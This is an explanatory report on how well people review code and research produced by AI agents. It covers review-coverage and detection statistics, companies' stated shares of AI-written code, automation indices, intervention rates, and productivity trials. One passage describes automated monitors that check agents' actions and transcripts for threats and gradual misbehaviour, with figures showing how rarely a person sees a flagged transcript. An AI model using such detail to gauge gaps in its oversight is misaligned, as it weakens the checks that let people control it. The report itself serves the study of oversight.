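# How well people understand and review code and research written by AI

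## Reviewing code and research, and how the quality of review is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the program's maintainers accept it. Research has looser customs with the same purpose: colleagues question an experiment, referees read a manuscript, and other groups try to repeat the result. Both practices developed for work that people produced at human speed. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. They now write much of the code at the companies that build them and do a growing part of the research. Organisations still commonly ask a person to approve this work. The value of that approval depends on how much of the work anyone reads, how well they understand it and how many of its errors they find.

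### From pull request to merge

A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase works on a copy and then submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a description. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The programmer, or a piece of software, picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on anything that bothers them. The programmer answers or revises, and the process repeats until the reviewers accept the request or someone closes it. An accepted change is merged, meaning it is added to the codebase. At Google, a satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and one such mark is enough by default.

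Automated tests run alongside human review. In Gerrit, a widely used review tool, a project can require one positive score from a reviewer and one from a "verifier", a person or program that runs the tests (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*). Once a change has both scores, Gerrit merges it automatically. Some teams now add an AI reviewer as a second check.

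Research has no built-in checkpoint like the merging of a pull request. A finding depends on the data, the code that processed it, the argument from the output to a conclusion, and the wording of the claim, and an error in any of these can leave the rest looking sound. Referees often have only the manuscript, so nobody outside the team reads the code unless someone asks for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI laboratories check work in units larger than a pull request. It defines a "contribution" as a piece of work for which a person or team is accountable and which changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment with its conclusions or a new training recipe. A contribution may involve many pull requests, or hundreds of AI agents running at once. Auditors would question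 the responsible people without letting them use AI, much as in a thesis defence. They would expect deep understanding of the design and of how the implementation behaves, but only good familiarity with the findings.

Suppose a pull request of 300 lines contains one wrong condition, and the program still runs and looks correct (a silent defect). Four separate facts about its review are easy to confuse:

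- Coverage: whether anyone other than the author reviewed it. Review coverage is the share of all changes for which this is true.
- Comprehension: whether the reviewer knows what the change does and why, well enough to explain, correct or extend it.
- Detection: whether the reviewer finds the wrong condition. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that reviewers find.
- Approval: whether the reviewer accepted the change.

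A reviewer can understand the design thoroughly and still miss a faulty condition in the code, or approve the change without opening it. Review tools record approvals but not whether the reviewer understood the change, so researchers use comments as a rough proxy. A review is substantive if the human reviewer wrote at least one comment, and a silent approval if they wrote none. The proxy is rough because a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct change.

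### How many defects get through

An escaped defect is an error that passes every check and enters the accepted work. With human review as the only check, simple accounting gives the expected number:

expected escaped defects = N × d × (1 − c × p)

Here N is the number of changes, d the average number of defects per change, c the review coverage and p the detection rate. Authors submit N × d defects. A share c of these are in changes that get reviewed, and reviewers find a share p of that group. All the other defects get through. The formula assumes that reviewed and unreviewed changes have the same average number of defects, and that authors fix everything reviewers find without breaking anything else, though neither assumption is quite true. The formula is a way to sort evidence by the quantity it relates to, not a finding.

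An invented example shows how the parts interact. A team triples its output while coverage and detection slip a little:

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month (N) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Defects per change (d) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Review coverage (c) | 90% | 80% |
| Detection rate (p) | 50% | 45% |
| Defects submitted | 200 | 600 |
| Defects found in review | 90 | 216 |
| Defects escaped | 110 | 384 |

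Reviewers find more than twice as many defects as before, but three and a half times as many escape. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of changes, since 330 defects would have escaped even if c and p had stayed the same. Escaped defects per change rise modestly, from 0.11 to about 0.13. To keep the monthly total of escaped defects at 110, the team would have to review every change and catch about 82% of the defects, or reduce d to below 0.06 at the new, lower levels of review.

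The same drop in c × p increases escaped defects by a larger proportion when review was good to begin with. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the number of escaped defects, whereas a fall from 0.45 to 0.40 raises it by about 9%. The formula has no separate variable for comprehension. Poor comprehension lowers p, because reviewers who do not follow a change miss more defects, and it later affects d, when people build on code they never understood. The formula also assumes that c and p do not depend on N, which is its most doubtful assumption because reviewers have limited time.

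### What human review caught before AI

Human review was incomplete even when humans wrote everything. In the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described in 1976, groups went through code line by line in long meetings, which most organisations found too slow. The lighter practice that replaced them still takes time. Slides by Bacchelli (2022) cite a 2019 survey in which about 70% of developers spent two to eight hours a week reviewing.

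The share of changes with a linked review varied widely between projects. In the data of McIntosh and colleagues, it was 98% in one release of Qt, a large programming framework, and 39% in a release of the graphics toolkit VTK. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found at least one human review comment on 26,685 of them, or 12%. The other 88% include both changes that someone read and liked and changes that nobody read, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. Because pull requests without human comments were already common in this 2022 study, a lack of comments is not enough to blame AI for silent approvals.

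Fregnan and colleagues measured the detection rate more cleanly in the same paper. They planted two bugs, an unchecked corner case and a missing "break" statement, in a change of five short files totaling at most 315 lines. They then asked 106 people, most of them working developers, to review it as they normally would. Fifty-two participants found the corner case and 50 found the missing statement, a detection rate of about 48%. Twenty-six found both bugs and 30 found neither. These figures exclude people who left no remarks and spent under ten minutes. Participants found the corner case more often when it was in the first file (61%) than in the last (36%). For the missing statement, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

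*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) reports a similar figure for quite different material, two sets of programs written under a training method in which developers review their own work. Code reviews found more than half of the defects when developers reviewed 200 lines an hour or less. One half is therefore a fair starting guess for p under decent conditions, though both studies used small, self-contained code and neither involved a reviewer with a backlog of requests.

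Advice on how much code to review at once, and how fast, is firmer than the evidence supports. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises a ten-month study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, completed in 2006. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. The article therefore recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. The study came from a vendor, Smart Bear Software, and its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the reviews were done with the company's own tool.

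The larger problem is that the Cisco study measured only the density of defects found, not the detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The lower density in long changes may mean only that they had fewer defects per line. The study also defined "defect" broadly, as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, according to notes by the blogger Conley. When authors had annotated their code for reviewers beforehand, reviewers found almost no defects, and Smart Bear concluded, after reading 300 such reviews, that the authors had already fixed their own mistakes. Yet when reviewers found few defects in long changes, the company took this as evidence of poor reviewing. By the article's own totals, the average review covered 1,280 lines, three times the recommended maximum, although a few huge submissions could account for that.

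Academic work also suggests that smaller changes are easier to review. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli ran an experiment with 50 participants, described in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports that participants in that experiment performed significantly better on small changes. Fregnan and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, working memory capacity was associated with finding defects that a reviewer can see only by combining separate places in the code, but had little association with finding other defects. This is a plausible reason why large changes are harder to review, but it doesn't support a cutoff at exactly 200 or 400 lines.

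Reviewers say that understanding the code is their main difficulty. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 people review code at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing among 44% of the programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, and 65 of those dealt with logical slips such as a wrong expression in a condition. Comments about readability and tidiness were twice as common as comments about defects. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time", and survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding. Nine in ten said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. The 14% is a share of the comments reviewers wrote, so it can't be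 used to estimate how many defects they missed.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) again names comprehension as the main challenge. *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, adds that reviewers depend on the rationale the author supplies. Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers often walked over and asked the author for it, which works only if the author knows the answer.

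If review works, code that got little of it should break more often after release. McIntosh and colleagues tested this on four releases of three open-source systems. They related the defects fixed in the six months after each release to the earlier review of each component, controlling for size, past defects and authorship. Coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, helped to explain defects in two of the four releases. Participation in review gave larger estimates. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five defects (rounded up) in a typical component once at least 84% of its changes had been approved only by their own authors. Most Qt 5.0.0 components had a review for every change, including 222 of the 254 with defects after release. The counts work out at defects in 18% of the fully reviewed components and 23% of the others, a gap that could be chance. In the next release the figures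 were 11% and 35%, a gap too large to be chance.

This result replicated poorly. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis on the same Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. The influence of the review measures varied greatly with the choice of variables, and models without any review measures fitted as well or better. The main explanatory variables were prior defects, size and authorship. McIntosh, who discussed the outcome with them, thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones do. Review can still be useful, since reviewers in experiments do find bugs, and troublesome components may attract extra scrutiny that masks its benefit. But it is unsafe to forecast additional bugs from a drop in logged comments or approvals.

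### What each kind of study can establish

A randomized trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, so it can show cause, though usually for a small group on limited tasks. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* did this on real work, randomly assigning team sizes across 88 inspections with a pool of 11 developers. A before-and-after field study follows an organisation through a change, such as the mid-sized company, cited by Newman and colleagues, that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. It shows how people work under real pressure, but it can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of others in the same months. Repository mining, the analysis of logged changes and comments, has the widest coverage and measures N and c well. It does not directly measure p or comprehension, and it relies on rough signs of escaped defects, such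 as reverts, which are later changes that undo an accepted one. Surveys can measure confusion and fatigue, which logs do not record, but people misjudge their own reviewing. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 73% of participants denied that position had affected whether they found the corner case. People who answer a survey may also differ from those who do not, and Newman and colleagues had a response rate of 9%. Company self-reports are often the only source on what happens inside a firm, but the company chooses the measure, decides what to publish and seldom releases the data others would need to check it.

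## How much of their code and research AI companies say AI does

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each said that AI writes at least three quarters of their code. The figures come from a keynote speech, a company essay and an interview, and each company counted in its own way.

| Company | Date | Stated AI share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code |
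| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and traceable to its model, Claude |
| OpenAI | 2026 | 80% | The company's code, unit not stated |

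Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the 75% figure at the company's Cloud Next conference. In the wording that Bodkin and colleagues cite, the figure counts only code that engineers had approved, so it doesn't measure how closely anyone checked the code before approving it.

Anthropic has explained its figure in the most detail. A footnote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines the 80% as a share of lines merged to production. The company's leaders had quoted 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed. The January range came from a spokesperson. Fortune (2026) reported it alongside a claim by Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent Claude Code, that AI wrote 100%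 of his code. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave no percentage and described the share of merged production code only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026).

OpenAI's 80% comes from an interview with its president, Greg Brockman, which Bodkin and colleagues cite from a video posted on X. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, produces 99.8% of weekly output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. The total includes only text from AI systems, so the figure compares Codex with OpenAI's other AI tools and doesn't measure how much code people write.

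### Why the shares can't be compared

The share of code attributed to AI can vary widely depending on how it is measured. In a hypothetical week, a team merges ten changes. An agent wrote one of them, which is 900 lines long. People wrote the other nine, at 100 lines each, with an autocomplete tool supplying a third of the text. AI then wrote 10% of the changes, 50% of the lines if only the agent counts, and 67% if accepted completions count too. If the team deletes half of the agent's lines within a month and no others, the agent's share of the remaining lines is 33%. A speaker could describe any of these figures as "the share of our code written by AI".

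Anthropic counts merged lines of code. Google's "new code" and Brockman's figure could each refer to lines, characters or something else. None of the companies' percentages measures code that is still in use months later.

How much review a given share of AI-written code implies also depends on the tool. A programmer who accepts the end of a line from an autocomplete tool has usually seen that line, while one who merges an agent's pull request may have seen none of the code. Google's reported share rose threefold from 2024 to 2026, as coding tools moved from suggesting snippets to writing whole changes, so the rise may understate the growth in code that nobody read as it was being written.

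Companies that don't build frontier models reported lower shares of AI-written code, at least until recently. Fortune cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and a similar figure at Salesforce. It also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions US programmers put on GitHub, a code-hosting site. That estimate comes from outside the companies, but it covers only public code in one language.

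The share of code written by AI also doesn't show the total amount of code, which matters more to reviewers. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, Claude's lines alone came to more than six times the engineer's old daily total. The remaining code also grew, to about 1.6 times the old total. This estimate is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, but it suggests that the number of lines to check rose much faster than the share alone would indicate.

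More lines of code don't mean proportionally more useful work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In the August risk report, it judged that its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had offered the explanation that AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. A reviewer still has to read this code if someone submits it for merging.

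### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code, because much research leaves no lines to attribute. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads". At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person.

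In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above and nothing at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition of "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". The human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. They point out that none of this requires understanding. The definition covers both a supervisor who reads the code and reruns the analysis and one who only glances at the final chart before approving it. Because the step from AL3 to AL4 is a step away from close direction, a rising index means at least that people are directing more of the work less closely.

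The ratings deserve some caution because Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The percentage also depends on how one divides the work into tasks and weights them. The direction of change is probably more reliable than the level, since a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by generous ratings unless the rating method changed.

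Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and a second one examines transcripts afterwards. The second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two per thousand, which implies that the second monitor leads a person to see about one in every one to two million transcripts. Anthropic designed the monitors to catch threats and gradual misbehaviour. They are unlikely to stop an experiment that is merely wrong, so the staff who asked for the work still have to find that kind of error.

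### How often people step in at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes figures on individual tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

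According to the same announcement, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. News reports disagree about whose hours these are. Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents took, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes them as the time a person would be expected to need. The second reading is more likely, because OpenAI's later report sorts tasks by estimated human hours. The newsletter The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's success charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. A human checker's findings would be most useful for those tasks.

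An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of tasks on their own when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. The other 75% were not necessarily failures, because the count would exclude tasks that an agent finished with a person's help. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

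The September figure is a share of successful tasks and the November figure is a share of all tasks, so the two can't be read as a trend. More importantly, an intervention rate can fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because people look less often. Bodkin and colleagues call the rate the closest published proxy for staff understanding, but note that it doesn't distinguish people who followed the code from people who only reacted to its output. For example, it counts both a researcher who reads the code and objects to a faulty comparison and one who sees a run crash and tells the agent to try again.

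Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether an agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. By that standard, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. This measure could similarly miss an error the user never noticed, because the session may contain no correction.

OpenAI's usage figures make it doubtful that researchers could follow everything their agents do. In October each researcher ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of continuous work by an agent) per calendar day, about eleven times the level in May. A researcher who spent eight hours a day, seven days a week, only checking this work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. Most of that hour may be waiting or routine steps that nobody needs to see. By mid-October, though, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once and more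 than a tenth at least sixteen, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

People still came up with most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Staff who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

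### What the staff say about reading the output

In its June essay, Anthropic describes engineers directing Claude and reviewing the code it writes. It predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Later it calls review "a new bottleneck", as if this had already happened. Either way, this implies that people at Anthropic still review enough code for others to wait on them.

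A month later, Cherny described a different arrangement in "Steps of AI Adoption", a document he posted on X on 16 July 2026, which put Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, the safeguards at step 3 are automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, there are hundreds or thousands of agents, and Claude starts most of them. Neither step requires documentation that a person could understand. Cherny created the product he is describing and has an interest in making this look like the natural path for other companies, but he is also well placed to know how Anthropic works.

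Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in "Personal Statement on AI Risk" (2026) that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. He also wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts on X under the pseudonym roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code "1-1.5 [model] generations ago".

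Selsam's remark about his own habits is first-hand evidence. His claim about researchers "in all parts of the stack" is an impression, and he offered it in a document meant to warn people. Roon's posts are pseudonymous and hedged. Bodkin and colleagues, who quote Selsam, Roon and Cherny, are arguing for audits of staff understanding, so they had reason to pick the strongest quotes. Still, the three accounts agree even though Cherny presents less human checking as progress and Selsam presents it as a loss. That agreement makes it credible that some people at both companies have largely stopped reading code, but it doesn't show how many.

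Other staff describe more caution. In OpenAI's November report, researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up, according to Infobae. The Russian report adds that staff still consider themselves better than the agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. These accounts can fit with Selsam's if researchers skip reviewing routine code and closely check work that is about to become expensive, but no published data show whether they do this.

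Anthropic published a quotation from one of its own employees about days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company chose to include it, with permission, alongside far more enthusiastic quotations, even though the admission was against its interest. The employee describes no longer understanding the work, rather than lacking time to review it.

### What the published figures leave out

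All these figures describe what AI produces, how independently it works or how often someone corrects it. None of them measures how much of that work people review or how often they catch problems in it. Bodkin and colleagues found no frontier AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. The companies also don't report whether the documentation matches the code. Anthropic and OpenAI have not set a level at which their automation figures would trigger a limit.

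Outsiders can measure review rates in open-source AI projects, but not inside the companies. That may partly change, as Anthropic plans to give third-party evaluators access comparable to its own employees', Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Neither plan includes testing what the staff understand, and Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for that purpose.

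The companies calculate their automation and success figures from records of sessions between staff and agents. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using the same records to track how often and for how long people inspect an agent's output, and how often they question it. Nobody has yet tried most of these measures, and the researchers caution that steady numbers would not prove that people understand the output well.

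## What the productivity trials show about time spent checking

Several research groups have timed programmers working with and without AI, mostly to learn whether the tools save time. Their results are also relevant to checking, because a programmer can finish sooner by not reading and correcting the AI's code. A trial that measures only speed would count that as a gain in productivity.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

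The most detailed trial is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are now far out of date, so the trial doesn't measure what current AI can do.

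Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. The researchers estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the programmer reported for the task, including any fixes after a colleague's review. AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. F is the forecast of how long the task would take without AI, which adjusts for difficulty, and ε is everything else. The estimated change in time, e^β − 1, was a 19% increase with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

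METR's staff also watched screen recordings and labelled what the programmers were doing, at a resolution of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

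These shares are too small for checking to explain the slowdown by itself. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and about 5 of waiting. Without either, it would still take about 103 minutes. This calculation is rough, because the shares come from 44 recordings and the 19% slowdown from all the tasks. The 9% probably also understates the time spent checking, because testing and debugging had a separate label, and running AI-written code to see whether it works is also checking.

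The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. After rejecting one, they either tried another prompt or gave up. One programmer "wasted at least an hour" on a task before undoing everything and writing the code himself. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. These last two figures are self-reported, but the programmers had good reason to be careful because they knew the code well and a colleague would usually review the result.

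The 19% covers only the author's hours, not that colleague's, so AI could have made review much slower or faster without affecting the result. There are two hints that AI added work, though either difference could be chance. Authors spent an average of 15 minutes making changes after review when they had used AI, against 9 minutes otherwise, and they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time. METR's researchers thought the quality of the pull requests looked similar in both groups, but they didn't plant errors or count the ones that got through, so the trial can't show what share of errors reviewers caught.

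### Why earlier trials found gains

Becker and colleagues compared their result with earlier trials that had found gains. Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to build a very basic web server. Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a trial at a company and set the tasks themselves. Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, reported three field experiments with developers doing their ordinary work.

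| Trial | Work | AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Small new program, with automatic tests supplied | Weaker than GPT-4 | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | Set tasks at a company | Model not reported | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work, counted in pull requests | Autocomplete | 26% more output |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks in large, mature projects | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% slower |

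Differences in the work are a better explanation for the disagreement than the age of the models. Age can't explain it, because the slowdown appeared with stronger models than those in the trials by Peng and Cui. Peng's developers started from scratch and could see the tests their program had to pass, so they could learn whether it worked without reading it closely. In a ten-year-old project, many of the requirements a change must meet aren't written down. One of METR's participants described a line that had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that the model had no information about. A test suite may not cover such a case, so someone who knows the project has to look for it.

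Experience matters too. In METR's trial, the slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers already knew how to do, while a programmer who was new to a tool thought AI had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues caution that their data are too thin for firm conclusions about such subgroups. The 26% figure in the trial by Cui and colleagues also measures something different, the number of pull requests, which people can increase by making each one smaller. The trials differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the results.

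### The second METR trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, when more developers were using coding agents. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

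METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

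An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds from the trial three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 14%.

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this concern. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks resembled that second group, the trial missed the tasks with the largest gains. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

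Some of the other problems METR reported also make checking harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. When they did, the two times they reported covered different amounts of checking. The update doesn't break down time by activity, so it has no figure for coding agents to compare with the 9% from early 2025.

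METR has since tried designs that don't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a November pilot, participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. Success on this task is also much easier to check than the correctness of a change to a large codebase, because a computer can measure how fast a script runs.

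Other methods give larger estimates, but readers have to take more on trust. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, which the author called a soft upper bound on the true gain. For evidence from inside AI companies, outsiders have to rely on what the companies allow to be published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

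### From written code to released software

A developer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily deliver software faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using data from 2022 to 2026. Because the tools weren't randomly assigned, the researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. People may adopt a tool just as they start a big project, which would inflate the estimates. However, the researchers found no difference in the two groups' earlier trends, and they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI as a check.

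The table shows developers' estimated output after adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, as a multiple of their output without these tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
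| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The most quoted contrast, between 180% more commits and 30% more releases, is uneven because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents because such agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% but still leaves a large gap.

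The size of each pull request may matter more to reviewers than the number of requests. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%. If all those lines went into pull requests, the average request became about five times as long. That is probably an overestimate, because some of the code surely never reached a pull request, but the amount to read very likely grew faster than the number of requests.

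Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a project that publishes a new version every month will have twelve releases a year even if each one contains more code and features. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from data such as app ratings and downloads. They found more new apps in the main app stores but no rise in total use, and couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

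Company records give more direct evidence on review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed coding activity, task lists and calendars from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review was the bottleneck that kept the coding gains from fully reaching the firms' output. The extra comments and revisions also suggest that reviewers hadn't simply started approving everything, at least on average.

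### How unchanged checking limits the total gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − w) + w / s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. For example, suppose a change takes ten hours of people's time: four to write, three to check, and three for everything else, such as deciding what to build and releasing it. The checking time includes both the author's and the reviewer's.

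| Writing speed | Writing (hours) | Checking (hours) | Other work (hours) | Total (hours) | Overall speedup | Checking as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 2 times | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 5 times | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 1.47 | 44% |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 1.56 | 47% |
| Instant | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.67 | 50% |

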